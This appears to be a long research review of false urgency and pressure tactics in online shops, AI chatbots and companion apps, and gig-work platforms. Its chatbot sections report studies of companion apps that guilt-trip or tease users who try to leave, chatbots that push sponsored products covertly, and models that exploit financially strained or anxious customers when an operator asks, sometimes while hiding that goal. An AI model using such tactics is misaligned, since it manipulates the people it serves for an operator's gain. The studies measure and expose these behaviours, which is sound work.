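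People chose the better target about 85% of the time overall. They chose it more often when the habit pointed towards it than when the targets followed no sequence, and less often when the habit pointed to the other target. About half of the participants reduced the habit's influence when it conflicted with their goal. A helpful habit gave them a head start towards the right answer, as in the simple model. A conflicting habit mainly slowed the build-up of evidence, which the simple model doesn't predict.

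Everyone in this experiment had the same time limit, so it shows how habits affect hurried choices but not how much the hurry contributed. Wagner and colleagues cite earlier work in which habits dominated very fast responses and deliberate choice took over when people had longer. But that shift happens within fractions of a second. A customer with 20 minutes has plenty of time to override a habitual response, so the deadline is more likely to harm their decision by making them read less and compare fewer policies.

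### Timers and scarcity claims in online shops

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur et al., 2019) found 393 countdown timers on 361 of about 11,000 shopping sites, or roughly 3%. A program revisited the sites every four hours for five days to see what happened when the timers ran out. In 157 cases (40%), the timer restarted with the same offer or the offer stayed available. The true share may have been higher, since five days is too short to catch a false timer that runs for a week. Low-stock messages were more common than timers, with 632 on 581 sites.

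Later checks by regulators have also found false timers, though their figures aren't directly comparable.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathur and co-authors, 2019 | About 11,000 shopping sites | 157 of 393 timers false |
| Dutch regulator, ACM | Thousands of online shops | Hundreds of timers, with 41 cases of false ones |
| European Commission, 2026 | 314 traders during Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales | 18% used timers, scarcity claims or similar pressure, more than half of them misleadingly |
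| Australian regulator, ACCC, 2025 sales | 50 retailers | About half made concerning claims of some kind, and some used misleading timers |

The European figure covers more than timers and comes from a sales period, so it doesn't show that false urgency has grown since 2019. The Australian figure of about a half is also easy to misread because it includes problems such as "sitewide" sales with exclusions in the small print.

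A shop may show a false timer because it never changed a default setting. *Fake urgency* describes Hurrify, a Shopify plugin that by default restarted its countdown when it reached zero. Larger firms have used restarting timers too. The mattress seller Emma Sleep had timers that reset when customers refreshed the page, according to *Misleading sales practices*, the law firm Gowling WLG's account of the British regulator's case against the company.

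How much timers increase sales is much less clear. Hmurovic, Lamberton and Goldsmith (2023) combined earlier results with new experiments in *Examining the Efficacy of Time Scarcity Marketing Promotions in Online Retail* and concluded that limited-time promotions may not raise shoppers' interest online as they do in physical shops. Online shoppers were more likely to see the time limit as a sales tactic. The promotions worked better when the deadline had a reason outside the shop's control, such as the customer's birthday or a change of season, but even then they didn't reliably beat the same offer without a limit.

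Lamberton's explanation, in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Online Shoppers Aren't Falling for Exploding Deals*, is that it is easy to look elsewhere online, whereas someone who dislikes a physical shop's offer has to drive to another shop. *Beyond the Shelf*, which reports four experiments, found that time limits and signs of other shoppers' interest made people more inclined to look for the same product at other online shops. In these cases the pressure encouraged the comparison that an expiring offer is supposed to prevent.

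Timers may do more harm when combined with other tactics. Citizens Advice's *Online Choice Architecture and Vulnerability* found that reference prices, such as a crossed-out "was" price, led people to overspend. The effect was stronger when the page also had time limits and distracting sights or sounds. Because the researchers added the time limits and distractions together, the result doesn't show how much the time limits contributed.

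Weak results for ordinary web timers don't rule out stronger effects in a conversation. Sugden and colleagues note that a time-limited offer deters comparison only if the period is quite short and starts separately for each customer. A banner saying that a sale ends on Sunday meets neither condition. A chat assistant can easily meet both, like a telephone seller whose price lasts only for the call. It can also give a personal reason for the deadline, and work by Hmurovic and colleagues suggests that this may make the deadline more effective.

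### Relying on AI advice when time is short

A hurried customer may lean more heavily on whatever advice is available. If a person gives an estimate, sees some advice and then gives a final answer, researchers can measure how far they moved towards it:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a doctor first says 40%, an AI system says 60% and the doctor settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

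Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a related method with 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. In a statistical model of the final answers, the AI's estimate had a moderate weight, which was larger under a time limit. The experts' own first estimates had slightly more weight than the AI's, with or without the limit.

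AI advice improved the experts' accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI. These errors were no more frequent under time pressure, but they were larger. More experienced experts relied on the system less. With only 28 participants and one task, the study provides little evidence of how common these errors are in hospitals.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found a similar pattern among 129 members of the public. Participants saw two photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and decided whether they showed the same person. They were then shown the answer given by a simulated face-recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own answer.

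Participants changed their answer in 17.7% of trials after 2 seconds and 14.8% after 10. Part of this difference arose because their first answers were worse when they had less time, so they disagreed more often with a system that was usually right. The advice raised their accuracy from 65% to 79% on average, and it helped most when they had the least time. They would still have done better by always accepting the system's answer.

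When the system was wrong, its advice lowered accuracy at every time limit. The drop was 44% with a 2-second limit and 31% with a 10-second limit, but the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which time pressure increased reliance on automated systems and another in which it reduced it.

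In both experiments, people gave their own answer before seeing the system's. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) notes that answering first slows people down and, according to earlier research, reduces overreliance. A customer who asks an assistant which policy to choose usually sees its recommendation before forming a view, so these results may understate how much a hurried customer would rely on it.

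Relying on AI can be sensible when time really is short. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read conflicting documents about a public issue and write an essay justifying a decision. Some could use a language model from the start, some only for the last third of the time, and some not at all.

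With 10 minutes, people who had the model from the start wrote better essays than those who began on their own, but with 30 minutes they wrote worse ones and remembered less of the documents. The extra time hardly helped them, perhaps because they didn't spend it working through the documents themselves.

Someone with 20 minutes to choose a policy may therefore be right to ask an assistant for help. The danger is that a sales assistant can both set the deadline and give the advice. If the broker earns £30 for each renewal, a short deadline leaves the customer less time to check the recommendation and gives them a good reason to rely on it. In all three experiments, the researchers set the time limits and the AI system had nothing to gain from the answer, so the results may differ when the system stands to gain.

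### Urgency in fraud made with AI

A fraudster uses urgency to stop the victim from checking the story and discovering the lie. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) describes advertisers who use personal data to aim scams at narrow audiences and pressure them with fake countdown timers or stock counts. Some also invent celebrity endorsements. Generative AI makes false endorsements easier to produce, and voice-cloning software lets a caller imitate a relative.

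Suppose a father gets a call in his daughter's voice, asking him to send £2,000 within ten minutes. He thinks it is 80% likely to be her. He could hang up and ring her usual number. If the call is fake, this saves him £2,000, so checking is worth 0.2 × £2,000 = £400 on average. If the call is real, the delay may do harm, which he has to multiply by 0.8, the chance that it is real. He should therefore check unless he thinks the delay would do more than £500 of harm.

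A late bill is unlikely to be that serious, so the caller has to describe something worse, such as an arrest or an operation that can't start until someone pays. With a more convincing voice, the caller can describe a less serious emergency. If the father is 95% sure he is talking to his daughter, he will skip the check once he expects the delay to do just over £105 of harm. So better imitation and stronger urgency can partly replace each other.

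Telling people to stay calm may not help much, because the father is weighing the risks sensibly given what he believes. A code word the family agreed on in advance is more useful. Asking for it takes a few seconds, so even a frightened parent loses almost nothing by checking. A bank that holds large payments to new accounts for a few hours also gives the victim time to discover the deception, although the hold also delays payments in genuine emergencies.

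### True, self-imposed and invented deadlines

A real deadline, such as a home insurance policy expiring on 30 June, exists for some reason other than the seller's wish to hurry the customer. The earlier the customer hears about it, the more time they have to compare policies.

A deadline is invented if nothing changes when the time runs out. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Urgency and price reduction claims* (2023), guidance from the British consumer regulator, applies this test to countdown clocks, which are misleading if the sale price continues after they run out. The regulator adds that a clock is also likely to mislead if the same price will return very soon, such as the following week.

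A seller can also set a short deadline and enforce it. Sometimes the deadline has a practical reason, such as an upcoming change in the wholesale price. But in Armstrong and Zhou's model, the seller enforces it only to keep buyers from looking elsewhere. A buyer facing such a deadline loses as much as one who believes an invented deadline, so checking whether a deadline is real doesn't show whether it serves the customer.

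People also set themselves deadlines, often to stop procrastinating. Sugden and colleagues mention that sales periods may counteract procrastination, an idea they take from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. The worked case can show how a deadline might help. Suppose the offer stays open, and the buyer values any cost or benefit after today at only 70% of its full amount. Looking at the rival today costs 5 now and brings a gain of 8 later, which the buyer values at 5.6, so looking today seems worth 0.6. Looking tomorrow seems worth 0.7 × (8 − 5) = 2.1. The buyer therefore puts it off until tomorrow, when the same reasoning applies again.

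If the buyer has to look today or not at all, 0.6 is better than nothing, so they look. This deadline is for comparing offers, whereas the seller's is for accepting one. On 20 June, an assistant working for the customer could suggest getting two more quotes by the 25th, then remind them. The customer would know who set the deadline and why, and could change it if something came up.

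## Pressure from chatbots and AI companions

Pressure from a chatbot may be a single sentence that nobody else sees, so it can be harder to investigate than a countdown timer on a shop's page, which an investigator can watch run out. A chatbot can hint at something interesting that it will tell the user only if they stay, or it can claim to be hurt when the user wants to leave. The hint is an incentive because it offers a benefit for staying. The claim of hurt discourages leaving, even if only by making the user feel guilty.

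AI companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support, have many chances to use this kind of pressure. Their users can read every message and usually know they are talking to software, but they may not consider that the company earns more when they stay longer, or that the feelings in the messages may be invented.

### The Center for Democracy & Technology's 37 patterns

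*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) lists 37 dark patterns that could appear in chatbots. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-liberties nonprofit, published the list in May. The researchers collected patterns that earlier studies had described on websites, in games and on social media, and kept those that could apply to a chatbot. They then worked out how each might look in a conversation and searched for examples in press reports and through their own test prompts. They covered AI companions and general assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

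The entry closest to false urgency is "pressured selling", which includes last-minute deals and limited-time offers. But the chatbot example is a persistent banner for premium features with no deadline, so it adds little evidence that chatbots invent deadlines.

ChatGPT counts how many messages a user has left with its better model and suggests a business plan to keep the conversation going. OpenAI sets and enforces this limit, much like a seller who sets a short deadline and keeps to it. According to a 2024 complaint, Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that only paying customers could open. A harsher tactic would be to charge people to keep a chatbot's memories or personality. Joshi and colleagues haven't seen a company do this, but they note that some users were distressed when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, an older model with a warm tone.

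Replika also rewards people for logging in on consecutive days, and they can spend the rewards on clothes or furniture for their companion. Users can see this reward schedule. The entry on variable rewards is more speculative. Unpredictable rewards tend to keep people on a platform, and chatbot replies already vary, so a company could increase the variation to hold users longer. The researchers give no case of a company doing so.

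Several entries concern how users leave a conversation. After a long session, ChatGPT may show a reminder to take a break, with a large black button for continuing and a line of plain text, "This was helpful", for leaving. ChatGPT has also ended answers with a teaser that offers to reveal more if the user wants it.

Some of the labels are hard to accept. "Safety blackmail" means using a moment of stress to ask for more data than necessary. In the researchers' example, ChatGPT offers to help interpret a user's lab results if the user shares them, and advises leaving out their name and ID number. Someone who has just asked about lab results may well find that offer useful.

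Joshi and colleagues say that their examples show how a pattern can appear, and that another session may produce a different reply. They don't measure how often each pattern occurs, how many people it affects or how much they lose. The list includes both daily nuisances and possible serious losses, so its length doesn't measure the amount of harm. It also includes no replies from the companies, which might defend a message limit as a way to control costs or a follow-up question as ordinary help.

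### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied one of these situations in much more detail in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one. When a user says goodbye, the app can detect that they are about to leave and can still reply.

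The researchers then tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a prepared goodbye, and classified the app's reply. They repeated this 200 times for each app. No actual user was trying to leave, although the paper's abstract calls these goodbyes "real farewells".

PolyBuzz responded to 59% of goodbyes with emotionally manipulative replies, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app, produced no such replies.

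Flourish was also the only app that sold no premium extras, which suggests the business model matters, although Chai carries advertising and had the lowest rate of the other five. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so some possessive lines may come from a character's role. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers wrote the tactics into the apps' instructions or training produced them.

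### How much longer people stayed

To measure the effect, the researchers built their own companion, Jessie, and had 1,161 people talk to it for 15 minutes. Each person then sent a goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. An "End Conversation" button appeared, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of goodbyes on the five apps | Average time people stayed with Jessie | Average messages they sent |
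|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 6% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Refusal to let the user go | 5% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demand for an answer | 7% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 13% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 8% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. The paper's headline result, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, is based on the number of messages. The baseline was very low, since at least three-quarters of the people who got a neutral reply sent nothing more. The tactic that kept people longest added 82 seconds.

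These people were paid to take part and were told to say goodbye after 15 minutes, so they hadn't decided to leave on their own. Someone who has to catch a train might ignore the same message. But regular users of a companion app may be more attached to it than strangers are to Jessie.

### Curiosity, anger and politeness

The participants also rated how they had felt just after reading the reply, and De Freitas and colleagues used these ratings to estimate which feelings accounted for the extra engagement. Enjoyment and guilt did not account for it. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people writing a sharp reply and then leaving.

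An experiment with 1,160 other people gives better evidence on curiosity. Those who got the hint rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with about 51 for those who got a neutral farewell. Enjoyment was about 57 in both groups. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't depend on building a relationship first.

The evidence on anger is weaker. People gave their ratings after the conversation ended, so an irritating exchange may have made them remember more anger than they felt at the start.

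The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people answered a manipulative message. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving. Around 43% were polite, and some offered to come back later, even after the chatbot had pretended to grab their arm. Only 15% expressed discomfort or pushed back. Replying politely therefore gives a chatbot more chances to keep someone who has already said twice that they want to leave.

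Forceful tactics could drive customers away. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye to a fictional companion and its reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 74 out of 100 after the refusal to let the user go, 46 after a neutral reply and 43 after the hint. People recognised the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but it didn't make them want to leave the app. The hint also held people longest, so a company that compared these results would have good reason to choose it.

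### Which patterns users recognise

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied when people notice manipulation and whether they mind it. They showed 34 regular chatbot users pairs of replies to the same message, without telling them in advance that one reply in each pair contained a dark pattern. The eleven patterns included flattery and unrequested product recommendations, but no false deadlines.

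Of 34 people, 31 recognised the product recommendations as manipulative, but only 19 recognised padding (a long answer or extra questions that prolong the conversation) and 17 recognised the flattery. People who missed a pattern often took it for normal chatbot friendliness or thoroughness, or were focused on the answer they needed.

The overall recognition rate is uncertain. Shi and colleagues report that participants recognised the patterns in 310 of 374 cases (83%), but also that the average participant recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns (68%). The interviewer explained each pattern that a participant had missed, so the higher figure may include patterns that participants recognised only after the explanation.

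Even when people recognised a pattern, they preferred the manipulative reply 18% of the time. Some enjoyed the flattery or found the recommendations convenient. People also disagreed about who was to blame. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 people blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When a chatbot produced doubtful academic references, slightly more people blamed the model than the company.

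Everyone in this study was under 30 and had used chatbots several times in the past month. They also had a neutral reply for comparison and a question that prompted them to look for manipulation, neither of which users have in a real conversation.

### Chatbots that sell and carry advertising

Advertising has already reached the large AI services. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended adverts to its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within six weeks, the ChatGPT adverts were reportedly earning money at an annual rate of about $100 million. Salvi and colleagues note that companies now experimenting with sponsored content earlier called advertising in chat "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

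Their experiment with sponsored books also tested what happens when a chatbot discloses or hides its promotion. In it, 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book to receive. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would pick one about 20% of the time.

| What people used | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
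|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

In the accuracy column, people who noticed no bias count as zero. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, compared with the 91% who spotted product recommendations in Shi's pairs of replies. The two studies used different conversations, but the gap suggests that people recognise a sales pitch much more easily when they see it next to a neutral answer than when they are shopping.

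Most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote, and position made little difference. The chatbot that hid its persuasion promoted sponsored books less successfully than the one that persuaded openly. It still doubled the rate expected by chance, and fewer than one person in six noticed any bias.

The labels lowered the choice of sponsored books by only 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The disclosures that Smith and colleagues tested worked much better, perhaps because they pointed out the manipulative phrases. Shoppers who see a "Sponsored" label learn that someone paid for the promotion, but not which part of the description to distrust, and the book may still be good.

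Harm is hard to establish in this study. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the rest. People could swap their book for a dollar, and the share who kept it was about the same whether or not a chatbot had persuaded them. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, but most people who had kept their book still wanted it. An insurance policy with a hidden exclusion could do far more harm, and the customer might not discover the exclusion until the insurer rejects a claim.

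*Just Ask for a Table* suggests a simple defence, which is to ask the chatbot for a table. In tests on twelve models, a request of about thirty tokens (pieces of words) was enough to defeat sponsored recommendations. This may work because a table sets prices and features side by side and leaves less room for a sales pitch. But users have to think of asking, and most people in the book experiment didn't know they had a reason to.

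### Tests that score a model's replies

Researchers can test a model more cheaply without human participants by sending it prepared messages and scoring its replies. *DarkBench* tested 14 models this way in 2025, using 660 messages. Other language models judged the replies and found a dark pattern in 48% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%.

The researchers wrote the messages to provoke dark patterns, so the 48% doesn't estimate how often ordinary users encounter them. The "user retention" category, which appeared in 77% of the relevant replies, covers attempts to create a sense of friendship. Unlike the goodbye study, the test didn't check whether a chatbot resisted when someone wanted to leave. The models tested are now old, and each reply answered a single message.

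Later tests try to cover more. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, 2025) sorts manipulative replies by seven kinds of harm, including economic harm and harm to autonomy. *CogManip* (2026) uses conversations of several turns, on the grounds that single replies differ too much from how people talk to AI systems. A test of single replies could miss a chatbot that becomes insistent only after the user has refused twice.

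The most relevant test for a sales assistant comes from *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models. The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, such as an airline customer choosing between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. They first asked each model many times which option it would recommend, and kept the decision only if the model clearly preferred one. They then told the model to get the customer to take the other option.

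Each customer message also came in two versions. In one the customer might write that money was extremely tight, and in the other that money was not an issue. Judges marked whether the reply used that remark as a reason to take the operator's option, to decide now or to stop asking other people. The researchers then calculated:

targeting = (G₁ − N₁) − (G₀ − N₀)

G is the share of replies that exploit the remark when the model has the operator's goal, and N is the share when it has no goal. The subscript 1 stands for the vulnerable customer and 0 for the other one. In a made-up example, the goal raises the share from 1% to 14% for customers short of money and from 1% to 4% for those who aren't, so the targeting effect is 13 − 3 = 10 percentage points. Subtracting the 3-point rise removes the extra selling that every customer gets.

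Across the nine open-source models, the real effect was 10.4 points for financial strain and 6.7 for anxiety. The models put no extra pressure on customers who said they had nobody to talk to, and they exploited customers who lacked knowledge slightly less often than those who claimed to be well informed. The models pushed the operator's option in 14% of replies without an instruction and in 54% after a plain one. The figure rose to 69% when the prompt offered 100 points for success and told the model to think about what the customer feared.

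OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol was the exception, pushing the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction, while three Gemini models followed a plain instruction in 86% to 91%. This shows that models don't have to obey such instructions, and that an operator's choice of model can matter as much to the customer as the wording of the prompt.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could detect the exploitation. Programs they trained on labelled examples correctly identified exploitative sales pressure 79% of the time from the reply alone, while general language models without that training reached 62% at best. This is better than Smith and colleagues achieved with their tactic labels, though the programs did worse on kinds of vulnerability they hadn't seen in training. It was even harder to tell whether an operator had ordered the pressure. When the model was instructed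 to hide its goal, detection was close to guessing until the training covered several styles of instruction.

### Measuring effects on people

Jiang and colleagues collected 619,600 replies without involving a single customer. An experiment on people's choices needs far more effort for each result. Suppose 30% of customers accept a renewal offer without a remark that the price may not last, and 36% accept with it. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

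n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates, and 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For acceptance rates of 30% and 36%, the formula gives about 960 people per group. To test 15 models under five kinds of instruction, as Jiang and colleagues did, researchers would need roughly 72,000 people. If the remark raised acceptance by only three points, they would need almost four times as many.

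Researchers must also decide what counts as harm. A judge can mark a sentence as pressure, but a customer who accepts an offer after reading that sentence may have been going to accept it anyway. A random comparison group shows how many choices changed but not which ones, and researchers must still judge whether the changed choices were worse. Asking participants for consent can put them on their guard, and damage such as growing dependence on a companion may take months to appear.

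A company that runs a chatbot can overcome some of these difficulties by testing two wordings on its customers and comparing the results. Independent researchers usually have neither the customers nor the records, so companies are likely to know much more about which kinds of pressure work.

Scoring model replies can't fill this gap. In a 2026 study of 10,101 participants by Akbulut and colleagues, cited by Jiang and colleagues, how often a model tried to manipulate people did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. Frequency and effect also differed in the goodbye research, where complaints that the user was leaving too soon were more than twice as common as hints of one more thing to say, but the hints added three times as much time.

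The five tactics added an estimated average of roughly 16 seconds per goodbye on the five apps, calculated by multiplying how often each tactic occurred by the time it added. The hints account for almost a third of this, though they followed only 6% of goodbyes. The estimate assumes that app users react as the people talking to Jessie did, and the average can be small even if a few people stay for hours.

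## Pay and prices set for each person

A ride-hailing driver may answer dozens of job offers in a day, soon learns what each choice paid, and cannot see other drivers' offers. Timed rewards steered people under similar conditions in the laboratory, but for drivers the rewards are their income. Delivery companies set a deadline for each order, and some shops and travel apps vary prices or discounts between customers.

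### How a job offer reaches a driver

Until 2023, Uber's fares in Britain depended on distance and time, and the company kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes the dynamic pricing that replaced this. When a passenger asks for a trip, Uber now calculates the fare and the driver's pay separately. Both depend on the place, the time, how likely the driver or passenger is to cancel, and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. The app shows a driver the pay and gives them a short time to accept before the trip goes to someone else, which makes each job a small exploding offer. Binns and colleagues studied whether drivers accepted trips but not how long they had to answer, so their work can't show how much the countdown matters.

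Uber hasn't published its formula. A platform that could predict each driver's answer might choose the pay *w* that makes this quantity as large as possible:

P(w) × (F − w) + (1 − P(w)) × V

Here F is the passenger's fare, P(w) is the chance that this driver accepts *w*, and V is what the platform expects to make if it has to offer the trip to another driver. Suppose the fare is £20 and V is £2. One driver never accepts less than £6, always accepts £14, and becomes steadily more likely to accept in between. The platform's best offer to this driver is £12. Another driver, who needs money tonight, never accepts less than £4 and always accepts £10. The best offer to this driver for the same trip is £10. If more drivers are waiting nearby and V rises to £6, the two offers fall to £10 and £9.

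It isn't clear that any company sets pay this way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer regulator, began an inquiry in October 2026 that covers the question. The agency says that pay offers may depend on opaque formulas, which might use a driver's phone usage or history of accepting offers, according to *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026). Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", using drivers' preferences and behaviour. That could mean sending drivers trips towards home or paying less to those who accept lower pay.

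Uber's app doesn't show drivers the passenger's fare, and Uber forbids them to ask the passenger. Since December 2024 the app has shown them Uber's average share for the week, but not its share of each trip. Drivers also don't know whether refusing a job affects their next offer. One driver told Binns and colleagues about turning down two jobs, getting no more, and thinking "I'd better accept whether it suits me or not". In the study's data, drivers whose hourly pay held up tended to accept more of their offers. This could be because Uber sends better jobs to drivers who accept more, or because drivers who are offered better jobs have less reason to refuse.

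Drivers can also earn bonuses for reaching targets, on top of their pay for each trip. Suppose an app promises £50 for completing 40 trips by Sunday night. A driver who has done 38 will take two more at £6 each, because together they bring in £62. A driver who has done 20 and can't reach 40 gets nothing extra. A platform that knew how many trips each person usually drives could set each target slightly above that number. There is less evidence about real bonuses. In *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, an investigation by the consumer organisation Consumer Reports, the American driver Stephanie King says that bonuses have shrunk since 2018 and that pay guarantees change as soon as drivers have worked out how much they need to drive.

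### Uber drivers' pay before and after dynamic pricing

Binns and colleagues got around the app's limits by using data protection law, which lets people in Britain demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. Through Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, 258 drivers shared records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
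|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including time waiting for jobs | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, counting only pick-ups and trips | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, and are adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. Hourly pay fell by 14% with waiting time included and by 3% without it, so most of the loss came from longer waits. In most months since 2023, these drivers spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

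Uber's mean share per trip stayed at 25%, but that average gives a £10 trip as much weight as a £40 one. If Uber keeps 10% of the first and 40% of the second, its mean share is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 total, or 34%. Binns and colleagues found that Uber took a larger share of expensive trips, sometimes more than half, and lost money on some others. The amount it kept per hour of driving, after paying the driver, rose by 38% between 2020–22 and 2023–24, though inflation may account for part of that.

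The evidence on predictability is weaker than it first looks. Binns and colleagues trained models on one year's trips and tested how well they predicted pay in another. They scored the models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, far worse than guessing the average. One trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024, so pay had not become random, and drivers might learn the new pattern in time. The researchers conclude that what drivers had learned before dynamic pricing may no longer help them, but a model trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on 2024, which doesn't fit that conclusion. Uber changed some of its data fields in February 2022, which may explain part of the drop in the 2023 score.

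In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber replied that it did not recognise the study's figures, that drivers see their potential earnings before accepting a trip, and that its average share over a week had been stable for several years. The last point is consistent with the study, which found no change in the mean share. The study's drivers were volunteers from among about 100,000 in Britain, and those with complaints were probably more likely to sign up. Passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed over the period, so the records can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay.

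American figures point to a similar split between driver and company. *FairFare* (2025) collected data on 76,625 rides from 45 drivers over almost eight years. Passengers paid $24.71 on average, and drivers received $13.60 (55%) before tips. In Consumer Reports' tests, Uber and Lyft kept between 43% and 49.5% of each fare. Uber puts its share at around 20%, and Lyft says it keeps well below 30%. Their figures are lower mainly because they first subtract what they spend on insurance.

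### Delivery deadlines in China

A delivery platform can pressure its workers through time as well as pay. In China, riders used to pay a fine for delivering a meal late. They told Seow and Zhang (2021), reporters for the news agency AFP, that the allotted time included cooking, which they couldn't control, and that the system made it hard to refuse orders from slow restaurants. Many felt they were risking their lives to arrive on time.

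That year Meituan, one of the largest platforms, explained how it sets delivery times. Caixin Global (2021) reported that four algorithms each estimate the arrival time and that Meituan uses the longest estimate. One of the algorithms is a machine learning model that bases its estimate on the order and local supply and demand.

If such a model learns from completed deliveries, deadlines can shrink without anyone deciding to shorten them. Suppose a delivery takes 40 minutes when the rider obeys traffic laws. Riders who fear a fine for lateness run red lights and finish in 36, so the model's estimate drops to 36 minutes. Riders then have to break the law to be on time, and those who want a margin have to go even faster. Taking the longest of four estimates prevents this only if at least one of them doesn't depend on the same hurried deliveries.

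The fines gave riders a strong reason to hurry. iChongqing, a regional news site, cites an industry white paper that put them at 7% to 15% of riders' monthly income. AFP reported average earnings of 7,700 yuan a month in 2021, which would make the fines about 540 to 1,155 yuan a month. A rider named Li told China Daily, a state-run newspaper, that the system used to assign up to 12 orders at once with very tight deadlines, and that riders sometimes had to risk traffic violations.

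The platforms have since changed both the fines and the time limits. TechNode (2024) reported that Meituan promised in December 2024 to replace late fines with a points system by the end of 2025. Reports of how many cities the new system had reached range from 22 to 80, perhaps because they count different groups of riders. Sixth Tone reported that Ele.me, another large platform, agreed with its drivers in September 2025 to phase out late penalties. JD.com ran trials in 25 cities. Li says that the fines ended in early 2026 and that trips are now limited to six or seven orders.

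In August 2026, Meituan, JD.com and Taobao Flash announced that they would stop counting the time riders spend at red lights. Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) describes the system, which several cities are introducing. Pausing the clock removes one reason to break the law, because waiting at the light no longer brings a rider closer to being late. A rider who runs the light can still start the next order sooner.

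Points can also put pressure on riders, depending on the consequences of losing them. Riders' reactions were mixed when China Daily reported on the trials in October 2025. Li now considers the work much safer, but that is one rider's account in a state newspaper. Accident figures from before and after the changes would be better evidence.

### Prices and discounts for each customer

Uber and Lyft told Consumer Reports that they use personal data to choose promotions, such as offers to win back customers who have stopped using the app, but not to set base fares. A personalised discount can have the same effect on what customers pay as a personalised fare. If the base fare is $15 and the app gives one of two customers $5 off, that customer pays $10 and the other pays $15.

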